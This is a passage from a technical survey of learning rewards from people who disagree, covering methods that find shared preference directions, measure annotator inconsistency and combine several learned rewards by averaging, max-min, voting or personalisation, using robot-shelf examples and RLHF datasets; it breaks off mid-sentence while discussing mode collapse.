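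Kalra and colleagues find the directions without knowing who gave which answer. They first train a network to represent trajectories as vectors by having it fill in hidden parts. For each comparison, they subtract the rejected trajectory's vector from the preferred one's. They then use principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences vary most. They keep each direction and its opposite, since one person may want what another avoids. In MO-Reacher, a simulated arm with four targets, two directions and their opposites were enough.

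A new user's weights depend on how well each direction explains their answers. The method averages the log probability of the answers under each direction, exponentiates each average and scales the results to add up to 1. Averages of −0.2 for "faster" and −1.7 for "slower" give weights of 0.82 and 0.18.

Anonymous comparisons reveal little about who wants what, but the method can probably work anyway because the new user's own answers supply most of the information about preferences. The directions mostly describe how the recorded trajectories differ. Reversing someone's choice turns a difference d into −d, and the two contribute equally to the spread of the cloud around zero. The choices therefore affect the directions only by moving the cloud's centre, which stays at zero when two equal groups want opposite things. This strategy is reasonable if the recordings vary in the ways that people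 care about.

When people's identities are available, a second version of the method uses them to place trajectories preferred by the same person close together. The table compares both versions with a single reward and the variational method.

| Test | Single reward | Variational | Directions, no identities | Directions, identities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted, driving | 70% | 67% | 79% | 85% |
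| Choices predicted, humanoid robot | 76% | 75% | 78% | 88% |
| Choices predicted, kitchen with two tasks | 50% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Choices predicted, kitchen with four tasks | 55% | 52% | 72% | 78% |
| Successful runs, kitchen with two tasks | 27% | 36% | 33% | 83% |
| Successful runs, kitchen with four tasks | 0% | 10% | 5% | 66% |

In the kitchen, each simulated user wants a robot arm to do one thing, such as open the microwave or move the kettle. Without identities, the method predicted choices well but produced poor policies. With two tasks, it predicted 90% of choices correctly, but the robot succeeded slightly less often than with the variational method, whose predictions were at chance level. Knowing which answers belong together affected the robot's behaviour much more than one would expect from the accuracy figures. But on MO-Reacher, the version without identities earned an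 average reward of 28.6, close to the 31.7 with identities and well above the variational method's 20.4.

The directions were also much faster to learn. For the humanoid robot, training without identities took 14 seconds, compared with five hours for the variational method. But in the harder tasks, each new user had to answer many questions, 180 in the kitchen with four tasks and 250 for the humanoid. The designer also has to choose the number of directions.

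The variational method did so badly in these experiments that they may not have been a fair test of it. Kalra and colleagues had trouble training it and attribute this to posterior collapse, in which the model ignores z. But they describe an encoder that began to output invalid numbers, which is a different fault.

Kalra and colleagues took the idea of shared directions from Luo and others (2025), who found the directions in the internal representations of pretrained language models. As Kalra and colleagues point out, that earlier work mainly measured how well the rewards predicted choices, and the kitchen results show why this isn't enough.

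### Learning from examples in the input

Large language models can pick up a pattern from examples in their input without retraining, which is called in-context learning. A reward model could do the same with a person's past choices, and would then need neither a fixed list of types nor a separate encoder. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, studied this approach in a one-layer transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) with simplified attention. They proved that the model's errors about some new users can persist no matter how many of those users' choices it is given.

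An example with one feature shows the error. Suppose the options in each pair differ only in whether the robot spills something. One person's weight on avoiding spills is 1, so they choose the clean run 73% of the time, while another's is 4, so they choose it 98% of the time. If a clean choice counts as +1 and a spill as −1, their averages are 0.46 and 0.96. The second weight is four times the first, but the second average is only about twice the first. This transformer can only multiply the average by a fixed number. A multiplier that turns 0.46 into 1 turns 0.96 into 2.1 instead of 4, so the model predicts that the second person will choose the clean run 89% of the time instead of 98%.

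Sun and colleagues conclude that even expressive transformers cannot adapt to unseen people from two-way choices. They propose also using the time each person takes to choose, since people tend to decide faster when they care more. Their proof doesn't support such a broad claim. The choices in the example contain enough information to recover both weights exactly. The simple transformer fails because it can only apply a fixed multiplier, and a model that could apply a curve instead would succeed.

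### Measuring disagreement without assigning it to anyone

Sometimes a designer only wants to know where people disagree. Distributional preference learning, by Siththaranjan and colleagues, gives each option a range of scores in place of a single one. In one version, the scores of option a follow a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a). To predict a choice, the model draws a score for each option independently and picks the higher one, so

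P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Compare an option whose mean score is 1 with one that always scores 0. If the first option's standard deviation is 0.5, it wins 98% of the time, and if the standard deviation is 2, it wins 69% of the time. An option that divides people therefore tends to win and lose less decisively than its average would suggest. A second version makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores.

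In an artificial test, people agreed on the value of options below a certain point on a scale, but each option above it was worth either a lot or nothing, with equal probability. The model correctly gave wide spreads only to options above that point.

A summary figure, r², describes a whole dataset. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between options, with the rest coming from spread within them:

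r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average σ²)

A low r² means something missing from the model's input strongly affects people's answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated r² for the Anthropic data in which annotators judged some responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness.

| Training data | r², normal version | r², version with separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
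| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both pooled | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave a clearly lower r² for the pooled data, although neither received the instructions behind each answer. The researchers could recognise one version's pooled result of 0.53 as low because they also had the separate datasets, whereas the other version gave 0.53 for harmlessness alone. Someone who had only pooled data would not know what value to expect, so r² is more useful for comparing datasets than for detecting mixed instructions in a single dataset.

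The spread also includes ordinary carelessness, and the model doesn't record how opinions about different options are correlated. In the hall, it could show that people are divided about both the left side and the right side, but not that those who like one dislike the other. It therefore cannot adapt to a particular user. Poddar and colleagues found that it predicted 49.6% of choices correctly on the UltraFeedback test with two types, about the same as a single reward.

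### Compared with a finite mixture

| | Finite mixture | Variational method | Shared directions | Distributional method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Few answers if the features are known; rankings help | Several answers from each of many people | Comparisons from a crowd, then 15 to 250 answers per new user in the tests | Comparisons from a crowd |
| Identities | Not needed if each ranking comes from one mode | Must know which answers share an author | Optional, but can greatly improve the policy | Not needed |
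| Ease of inspection | Good with named features and few modes | Poor, with up to 1,024 unnamed numbers | Moderate, by comparing clips at each end of a direction | Good for finding disputed options |
| Known failure | Wrong number of modes, or a poor starting point | Collapse into a single reward | Good predictions but poor behaviour | Cannot tell who disagrees |

Myers and colleagues fitted two modes to 15 rankings, while Poddar and colleagues used 5,000 sets of answers for the maze and 10,000 for the robot arm. Much of the difference in data comes from learning the features as well as the preferences, and a mixture built on a neural network needs plenty of data too.

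Poddar and colleagues, Kim and Kim, and Kalra and colleagues did not compare their methods with a finite mixture in their tests. Since their simulated users mostly belonged to a few distinct types, a mixture might well have performed as well as their methods. For a robot with a handful of named features and little data, a mixture is the safer choice, because a designer can read the weights and notice when two modes are the same. Continuous methods make more sense for a chatbot with thousands of regular users, whose tastes vary in too many ways to list.

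The two approaches can also be combined. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) keep each user's data on that user's device, which leaves little data in any one place. They found that the variational method collapsed in this setting too. They replace the fixed prior with a weighted mixture of other users' distributions, and each device learns which users to rely on. A central server also sorts users into a chosen number of groups, and training pulls each user's z towards the centre of their group. People can still differ by degree within a group, but someone again has to choose the number of groups.

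## How can a valid difference be told from a mistake?

Mixtures and continuous models learn any pattern that helps them predict people's answers, including consistent mistakes. Suppose the banana user who considers the toy shelf the worst place for food misreads the instructions and clicks on the worst clip first. Their ranking will then most likely be recorded as bottom, top, middle, which is also the most likely ranking from the other user, who likes the toy shelf best. If enough people make the same mistake, a mixture will learn a mode for them. That mode's weights will look sensible and it will predict their next rankings well, but a robot that acts on it will put their bananas on the toy shelf.

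Careless habits can also be mistaken for valid differences. Some people may click the clips from left to right. If the page shuffles the clips each time, a mixture model may give these people a mode with reward weights near zero. But if slow runs tend to appear on the left, the habit will look like a preference for slow robots.

A good fit therefore can't show that a mode is valid. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which is about people who label the same text differently, counts a label as an error when the reason for it is invalid, such as sloppiness, a misunderstood instruction or a faulty interface. It treats differences that come from an ambiguous task or personal judgement as valid. Rankings don't record reasons, so a designer needs other evidence to tell the two apart. Data can show whether a difference lasts, but that doesn't settle whether it is acceptable.

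### Three ways to get an even split

When anonymous answers to a two-way choice split evenly, they can't show whether people answered at random, formed two groups with firm and opposite preferences, or had no preference and were forced to pick. Saravanan and colleagues work out exactly how much such answers leave undetermined.

They score an answer as +1 for the first option, −1 for the second and 0 for no preference. Each person has an average score m on the question, which is what they would average if they could answer it afresh many times. Three numbers then describe the population:

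- μ is the average of m over everyone, or the overall preference.
- τ is the variance of m between people, or the lasting disagreement.
- α is the share of answers that would be "no preference" if the form allowed it.

When the form forces a choice, the model assumes that people without a preference toss a fair coin. The first option then gets a share of (1 + μ)/2, so the answers determine μ. The other two numbers can take any values from zero upwards that satisfy

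α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

For example, if 70% of answers favour the first option, μ is 0.4. Everyone might pick it 70% of the time, which makes τ zero. Or 70% of people might always pick it and the rest never, which makes τ 0.84. Or 40% might always pick it while the other 60% have no preference and pick each option half the time, which makes α 0.6 and τ 0.24.

### Asking the same person twice

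The remedy is to ask some people the same question again. Answers from two different people disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2. Two answers from one person share that person's m, so they disagree with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2. The second rate is lower by τ/2, which is half the lasting disagreement.

| Population | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | Decline to choose, if allowed |
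|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The gap is 0.5 and τ is 1 when people split into two firm camps, and both are 0 when the answers are pure noise. Most real questions probably lie in between. If half the people pick the top shelf 80% of the time and the other half pick it 20% of the time, two people chosen at random disagree 50% of the time, and one person asked twice gives different answers 32% of the time. The gap is then 0.18 and τ is 0.36.

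Asking the same question repeatedly can't separate people who answer at random from people who have no preference but must pick, because both groups contradict themselves half the time. Letting people decline to choose separates these two groups, but it doesn't separate people who answer at random from two camps with firm, opposite preferences. A designer needs both kinds of data to distinguish all three populations. A single "no preference" button also mixes people who think the options are equally good with people who can't compare them, so Saravanan and colleagues suggest a separate button for each.

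Forced choices can make people appear to have a preference when they have none. If people without a preference click the left-hand clip 80% of the time, the data will show a strong preference for whichever clip was on the left. If half of them always click left and half always click right, the repeat test will appear to show two groups with consistent, opposite preferences. Swapping the sides before asking again would reveal this habit, because people who always click on one side would then contradict their first answers.

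#### What the test assumes

Saravanan and colleagues use their measures to decide how to handle disagreement. If α is above a threshold, the designer should ask for richer answers. If α is low and τ is high, the system should adapt to each person. If both are low, it can treat the disagreement as noise. They tested this rule only on synthetic data that followed their model, and in the simulated populations τ and α were at least 0.13 away from a threshold of 0.15. The rule reliably led to the right choice with 512 ordinary answers to each question and up to 64 each of the repeated and optional kinds.

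The mathematical guarantee needs far more data. One question, with a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, requires about 61,000 ordinary answers, 15,000 repeated pairs and 1,000 answers with the option to decline. The bound is cautious, and the simulations suggest that much less data can be enough, but real people's answers may be messier than simulated ones.

The test also assumes that whatever makes people differ stays the same both times they are asked. The LunarLander participants, who worked under one of two instructions chosen at random, would break this assumption. Suppose one instruction always leads people to choose flight A and the other flight B. A participant asked twice would get different instructions 48% of the time, and so would contradict themselves that often. Two different participants would disagree at the same rate, so the rule would dismiss as noise a difference that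 the experimenters had deliberately created. The same problem would arise with a timid driver who drives aggressively when in a hurry. To avoid it, a researcher has to repeat the question in the same circumstances or record the circumstances each time.

Liu and colleagues point out that the same annotator can be reliable on some kinds of request and much less reliable on others, so a single measure of carefulness per person is too coarse. For example, repeating a few questions about shelves would not show how carefully somebody judges speed.

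### How stable are real answers?

In a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own past questions, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases. Agreement was 74% when the first answer had been "much better" and 59% when it had been "slightly better", which fits the idea that people are less consistent when they care less.

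The researchers then trained and tested their reward model only on the "much better" answers. This makes the data cleaner but gives people with mild preferences less influence on the result. The form also had an "about the same" option, which people chose in 148 of 821 usable judgements. A form with only two options would have recorded each of those as a preference. Because each participant judged responses to their own questions, there is no rate of disagreement between people to compare with the repeat rate, so the test cannot show how much of the disagreement lasts.

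Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two larger datasets used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training chatbots on people's judgements. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, they score how harmful a request is. The researchers compared the scores that the same person gave to pairs of very similar items. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9%), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

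The second figure probably overstates the problem. The 673 cases came from 100 people's scores on only seven pairs of requests, and the researchers judged that four of those pairs differed in ways that should change the score. For the other three pairs, where both requests meant the same thing, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

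In 44 of the PRISM cases, the person had given different scores to the same response to the same request. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as "non-attitudes", where someone gives an answer without having an opinion, such as one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a chatbot's reply to "Hello". They attributed another 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. They put four down to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view.

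These proportions do not show how common non-attitudes are among all answers, because the researchers selected cases where the scores had changed by at least 15 points. A constructed preference is also not always a mistake. The answer about Kanye can seem balanced one day and evasive another, and both are reasonable readings. In a repeat test, the change would count as noise, as it would with LunarLander.

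Removing inconsistent people can also change the results. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and filtering out the highly inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases judgements of harm. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores may come from the scale, since someone who scores almost everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, filtering the data makes the system stricter, and the researchers leave open whether that would improve a reward model.

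#### Mistakes that pass the test

Tests of this kind cannot detect a consistent misreading, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting. Each will answer the same way when retested next week, so their disagreement will appear lasting. But they may have the same preferences and only need a clearer question.

More elaborate statistics have the same problem. *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates both each annotator's competence and the consistent differences between groups of annotators, so that it can reduce the effect of spam without treating every unusual answer as an error. But a group that had misunderstood the instructions in the same way would look like any other group with its own view. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing people about how they understood the question. Asking the user who clicked the clips in the wrong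 order what the first click meant would be more useful than collecting many more rankings.

### When one person accepts several answers

People who disagree about the best answer may still accept each other's choices. One person might say Malaysia became independent in 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, while another might say 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that picking a single best answer can discard valid ones.

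In one study, 20 Malaysians from a range of ethnic groups and ages judged chatbot responses to 107 questions on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each question had three responses, and three participants marked each response as acceptable or not, with a short reason. They could accept any number of the three, including none. For 85 of the questions (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. Participants accepted more than one response 70% of the time.

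The 79% is not strong evidence of several valid points of view, because chance could produce it. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would have had two or more responses with majority support. The written reasons are better evidence. In one case, all three participants accepted practical advice about a village proverb, and two also accepted a response that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation instead of an insult. Such reasons suggest that at least some of the extra acceptances were considered judgements.

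The study also did not train a reward model. A learned reward scores every response, so it still includes the second-best one, although a policy that always chooses the top score will never produce that response. The study is more useful as a guide to collecting people's judgments. If someone finds two responses equally acceptable, a ranking forces them to put one first, and a learner may mistake the arbitrary order for a preference. Asking them to mark each response as acceptable or not avoids this, but it doesn't show which acceptable response they like better.

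### Why behaviour can't settle what is valid

Even after a designer has established that a difference lasts and that everybody understood the question, the difference could still reflect a bias that people would disown, or a preference that harms others. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal even what one person wants. They describe a person as a reward function together with a "planner", the process that turns the reward into actions, biases included. Any reward function can explain any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Someone who always puts food on the middle shelf may want it there, or may want it kept off that shelf and get it wrong every time.

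A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the second account, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged and makes the explanation hardly more complicated. Some absurd accounts are even simpler than the sensible one, which has to describe the person's actual biases. For example, one can say that a person wants exactly what they do at every moment, or that they want nothing and just act.

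*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the same result, points out that data cannot change the relative probability of two explanations that make identical predictions. The Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models avoid this problem by assuming that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This assumption is usually reasonable, but it leads the models to infer the wrong reward for someone who clicks the worst clip first.

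Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to the philosopher David Hume's argument that facts about what is do not by themselves show what ought to be. A learner needs some "normative assumptions" about which behaviour counts as a mistake. They note that people often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests they share many such assumptions. Saravanan and colleagues say that lasting disagreement may reflect different values or only different interpretations of the task.

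### Who decides what is acceptable?

A designer could set limits that apply to every mode and accept any difference within them. For example, a robot could use any shelf at any speed as long as it never hits anyone. Such limits are easy to state and don't require a judgement about each person's taste. But people may disagree about the limits. A rule against knocking things over would exclude the user who risks spilling fruit to keep the banana with it. Limits based on people's judgements also depend on whose judgements count, as the changed verdicts in PluriHarms show. And limits don't rule out harmless errors, so the user who clicked in the wrong order would still get a banana among the toys.

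Other people could instead review the reasons behind the answers. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried this in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators said whether the first sentence in each of 500 pairs made the second true, false or neither. They could give more than one label, with a short reason for each. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. They upheld 88.6% of their own reasons, and a majority of the other annotators upheld 82.8%.

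In one pair, the first sentence said that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second said that they could cost as much as $5. One annotator marked the second sentence as true, but on review nobody accepted the reason, not even its writer. Another marked it as false and later withdrew the reason, although two of the other three annotators accepted it. Writing and rereading reasons helps people find their own mistakes. Some may also have changed their minds because they saw what the others had written.

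But outside review can remove differences that people stand by. The average number of labels per pair fell from 1.76 to 1.50 when the annotators judged their own reasons, and to 1.28 when they judged each other's. Reviewers also have some basis for judging what a sentence means, whereas four people who never keep food near toys might reject the first banana user's preference just because they don't share it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical check of whether a labelling task fits better with one shared truth or with a separate truth for each person. Review is easier to justify when the truth is shared.

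The remaining option is to accept whatever people consistently choose. This stops reviewers and designers from overruling unusual tastes, and it is probably the right default for shelves and walking speeds. But people can be consistently wrong about what serves their own aims, or consistently want something that harms others. Taken to the extreme, this option becomes one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd accounts, in which people want whatever they do and never make mistakes.

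A designer can make this option safer by showing people what the system has learned about them. The user who clicked the worst clip first would see the robot put a banana among the toys and could object, while the user who prefers that shelf would confirm it. This check relies on the person's own judgement, so limits or outside review are still needed for biases the person doesn't notice and preferences that harm someone else.

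## How should a machine act when it has learned several rewards?

After a designer has decided which modes deserve weight, the robot must still choose where to put the banana. Suppose it has learned two rewards, one for 60% of its users and one for the other 40%.

| Shelf | Top-shelf users (60%) | Bottom-shelf users (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Middle | 5 | 4 | 4.6 |
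| Bottom | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Suppose also, for the moment, that a point of reward means the same for everybody. Different rules then lead to different shelves.

| Rule | Choice | Top-shelf users get | Bottom-shelf users get | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Top | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Best for the worst-off | Middle | 5 | 4 | 4.6 |
| Vote | Top | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Pareto set | Keeps all three | n/a | n/a | n/a |
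| Find out who the user is | User's favourite | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Guess, and be right 90% of the time | Likely favourite | 9 | 9 | 9 |

### Averaging

Someone who didn't know which group they would belong to could expect the highest reward from the top shelf. Shirali and colleagues give a more technical argument for averaging. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of a reward function, so the bottom-shelf users' rewards could equally be 20, 24 and 30. This adds 8 to every shelf's average and leaves the order unchanged. They prove that, under mild conditions, a rule that combines the groups' rewards for each option always keeps the options in the same order after such a shift only if it is a weighted sum. They favour equal weight for every person, because unequal weights need a strong justification.

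But the top shelf gives 40% of users nothing. A robot that put a banana there every day would always let down the same people, and the average reward would be just as high as if everyone took turns being let down.

### Protecting the worst-off

A max-min rule picks the option whose lowest reward to anyone is highest. Here the lowest rewards are 0, 4 and 0, so the robot uses the middle shelf. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) apply this rule to language models in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They appeal to the egalitarian principle that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. Their algorithm first sorts people into groups and fits a reward to each group by expectation-maximisation. Then, at each training step, it finds the group that the current policy serves worst and adjusts the policy to raise that group's reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

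A policy can also choose at random. Tossing a coin between the top and bottom shelves gives each group an average of 5, while the middle shelf gives the bottom-shelf users only 4. Over many bananas, the coin is better for the worst-off group, though one group gets 0 on each toss.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested GPT-2 with simulated users, of whom 80% wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A policy trained on a single reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the max-min policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short. But the two groups' preferences were compatible, so neither had to give anything up. They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on three pairs of groups, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

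| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% and 60.0% | 54.5% and 56.0% | 57.8% and 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% and 52.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 55.9% and 52.6% |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 55.1% and 45.1% | 54.0% and 46.0% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

With a 10:1 split, the single reward left every minority worse off than the original model did. But the max-min method learned its rewards from equal groups, so the fairest comparison is with the second row, where its advantage is 1 to 8 points. Each figure comes from only 50 prompts, so chance alone can easily move it by 10 points.

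Max-min also gives very small groups a large influence. If only 1% of users preferred the bottom shelf, the deterministic rule would still choose the middle one, and the average reward would be 4.99 instead of 9.9. A spurious mode learned from a few people who misread the instructions would affect the choice as much as a real one.

The missing zero point is also a serious problem for max-min. If the bottom-shelf users' rewards are 20, 24 and 30, the top-shelf users are the worst off on every shelf, so max-min picks the top, but if those rewards are −20, −16 and −10, it picks the bottom. No comparison can show which version is right. A designer can set each group's least favourite shelf to 0, as in the example, but that choice then affects which shelf max-min picks.

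*MPO* (2025) shows that max-min training is closely related to averaging, because it maximises the average under the least favourable weights. In the example, those weights are 50:50, which makes the top and bottom shelves tie at 5. The paper also argues that competing objectives make training unstable, and that training several reward models and then optimising against them takes a lot of computation.

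### Can rewards be added across people?

Freedman notes in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) that the overall size of a person's learned weights reflects both how strongly they feel and how consistently they answer. We therefore can't assume, as we have so far, that a point of reward means the same for everyone.

Suppose the top-shelf users feel as strongly as before but answer half as carefully because they are tired or in a hurry. The learner will record their rewards as 5, 2.5 and 0. The averages become 3 for the top shelf, 3.1 for the middle and 4 for the bottom, so the robot now uses the bottom shelf even though most users still prefer the top.

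People's choices barely distinguish a gap of 5 from a gap of 10, so the scale is even less reliable for gaps this large and depends mostly on the prior or on when training stopped.

The proof by Shirali and colleagues doesn't solve this, because it assumes that the same formula relates everyone's rewards to their choices. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards doesn't change which action has the highest average reward, but multiplying them by a positive constant can.

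A common fix is to rescale each person's rewards to run from 0 to 1. This stops careful people from outweighing careless ones, but it assumes that everyone cares equally about the gap between their best and worst options. A user who barely notices where the banana goes then counts as much as one who can't reach the top shelf. Asking for ratings instead of comparisons doesn't solve this, since one person's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3. Comparing people requires an assumption that the choice data can't provide.

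### Voting over learned rewards

Voting doesn't require the learned rewards to share a common scale, because it uses only the order in which each reward ranks the options. In the example, the top shelf wins under any ordinary voting rule, since 60% of users rank it first.

Freedman proposes using such votes in a chatbot. The system learns rewards for many people, each as a weighted sum of a few shared rewards. For each request, a language model writes several candidate responses, a "jury" of learned rewards ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. An auditor can then see how each juror voted and why a response won. This is impossible with a single pooled reward, because its Borda count is implicit. As values change, the designer can fit weights for new jurors without relearning the shared rewards.

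The voting rule can change which candidate wins. Suppose the candidates include two spots on the top shelf, left and right. If the top-shelf users divide evenly between them, each spot gets 30% of first choices and the bottom shelf wins a plurality vote with 40%. Instant-runoff voting eliminates the weakest candidate and transfers its votes, so one of the two top spots receives the other's votes and wins with 60%. Freedman prefers this rule because language models tend to write clusters of similar responses.

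To test the idea, Freedman simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, choosing by hand how much weight each period gave to six moral concerns, such as care, equality and respect for authority. The learned rewards ranked between 86% and 91% of response pairs in the same order as the true rewards. Juries of 30 then voted, using four voting rules, on responses to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft.

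The four rules chose the same response in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but on only one question out of three when the jurors came from all three centuries. On marriage, for example, plurality and instant runoff most often elected one response, while Borda and Copeland's method, which counts wins in head-to-head majority contests, most often elected another. The choice of rule therefore matters most when jurors differ, which is also when people most need a fair rule. But Freedman wrote both the jurors' values and the descriptions of the responses, so we can't tell from the test how often real juries would disagree.

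Ignoring scale can let a majority's slight preference outweigh a minority's strong one, as can happen with a pooled reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also lists the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem among the limits on voting. With three or more possible winners, a voter can sometimes gain by lying under any deterministic rule that has no dictator.

Another voting method, Nash learning from human feedback, can pick between options at random. It uses a mix of options that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. If three equal groups ranked the shelves so that top beat middle, middle beat bottom and bottom beat top, the robot would use each shelf a third of the time. In the worst case, this method can roughly halve the distortion of a pooled reward. *Distortion of AI Alignment* proves that when the policy must also stay close to a reference policy, the worst-case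 distortion of a pooled reward can grow exponentially with people's carefulness, while that of the Nash method still grows only in proportion to it.

### Keeping a Pareto set

An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option is better for one group without being worse for another. All three shelves are Pareto-optimal, but the kitchen floor, at −5 for everyone, would not be. The test does not depend on the zero point or scale of each group's rewards. It would have stopped the robot in the hall from walking through a puddle that everyone wanted to avoid.

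*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) uses lexicase selection to search for such a set. It starts with many candidate rewards or policies and puts the human comparisons in a random order. It keeps the candidates that agree best with the first comparison, then filters those by the second, and so on. Each new shuffle puts different people's comparisons first, so repeating the process produces a varied set that includes candidates that suit small groups.

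It can also produce candidate rewards that no group holds. One shuffle might begin with a bottom-shelf user who prefers the middle shelf to the top, then a top-shelf user who prefers the middle to the bottom. A reward that ranks the middle shelf first would remain a candidate after both, although neither group holds it.

The larger difficulty is that the robot still has to choose one option from the set. Kalra and colleagues raise this objection to methods that return a set of rewards, which they contrast with their own method of building a policy for each new user. More groups usually make the set larger, so the designer may have to choose among nearly all the original options. Letting the robot choose at random can shrink the set a little. The coin toss between the top and bottom shelves gives the groups 5 and 5 on average, which is better than the 5 and 4 from the middle shelf. A Pareto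 set is most useful as a first step that removes bad options before somebody applies another rule to choose among the rest.

### Finding out who the user is

If the robot serves one user at a time, it doesn't have to choose between the groups. Knowing which group the user belongs to raises the average reward per banana from 6 to 10, a gain of 4 points. A guess that is right 90% of the time raises it to 9, a gain of 3. If asking the necessary questions annoys the user as much as losing 12 points would, the gain makes up for the annoyance after three bananas with a certain answer and after four with the 90% guess.

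If the robot acts on a guess that is right less than 60% of the time, it does worse than if it always used the top shelf. A good compromise makes asking less valuable. If the middle shelf were worth 8 to everyone, the robot could get 8 without asking or guessing. A fully reliable answer would then add only 2 points, and a guess would have to be right more than 80% of the time to help.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) studies systems that already have some information about their users, such as their age or settings. People belong to several groups at once, and learning separately for every combination leaves little data for each. The paper's algorithm keeps one mix of options for each group and gives each user a weighted blend of their groups' mixes. After every comparison, it gives more weight to the groups whose mixes would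 have done better than the blend.

They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using six overlapping groups. One contained everyone, and the other five were based on age, expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The algorithm received one simulated comparison per person, and the ratings served as rewards. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 kinds of reader and rated six answers to why the sky is blue. The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group, where 1 means the group does as well as it would with its own best fixed mix.

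| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Mix depends on the user's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| One mix for everyone, same algorithm | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| One mix for everyone, Nash method | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Knowing the groups helped in both tests. But for the coffees, choosing at random served the worst-off group almost as well as knowing the groups did, and better than either method that learned one mix for everyone. Those methods raised the average by following the majority, which left some smaller groups worse off. Brodkey and colleagues also limited how far any mix could move from equal shares, so no coffee could make up more than about 73% of servings. This limit narrows the differences between methods. They picked the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data, so groups chosen in advance might help less.

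Personalising avoids most of the problems of comparing people's rewards, since the best shelf for one user doesn't depend on the scale of anyone else's. But it doesn't determine where a robot should put the bananas in a shared household. Personalising also depends on the robot being able to act on what it learns, and Kalra and colleagues point out that predicting people's choices accurately doesn't guarantee a policy that behaves as they want.

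### Why a correct reward doesn't ensure variety

Even a perfectly learned reward can lead to monotonous behaviour. If a user likes the top and bottom shelves equally, a policy that always uses the top one earns as much reward as a policy that alternates. This is fine if the user only wants the banana put away, but it is a problem when people want several ideas from a chatbot or chemists want many different candidate drugs.

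Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ordinary training actively reduces variety. (In their title, "mode" means a kind of outcome, not one of several reward functions.) They consider a policy that gives each outcome a score and turns the scores into probabilities by the exponential rule. If outcome i has probability p_i and reward r_i, and the policy's current average reward is r̄, training changes the balance between two outcomes at the rate

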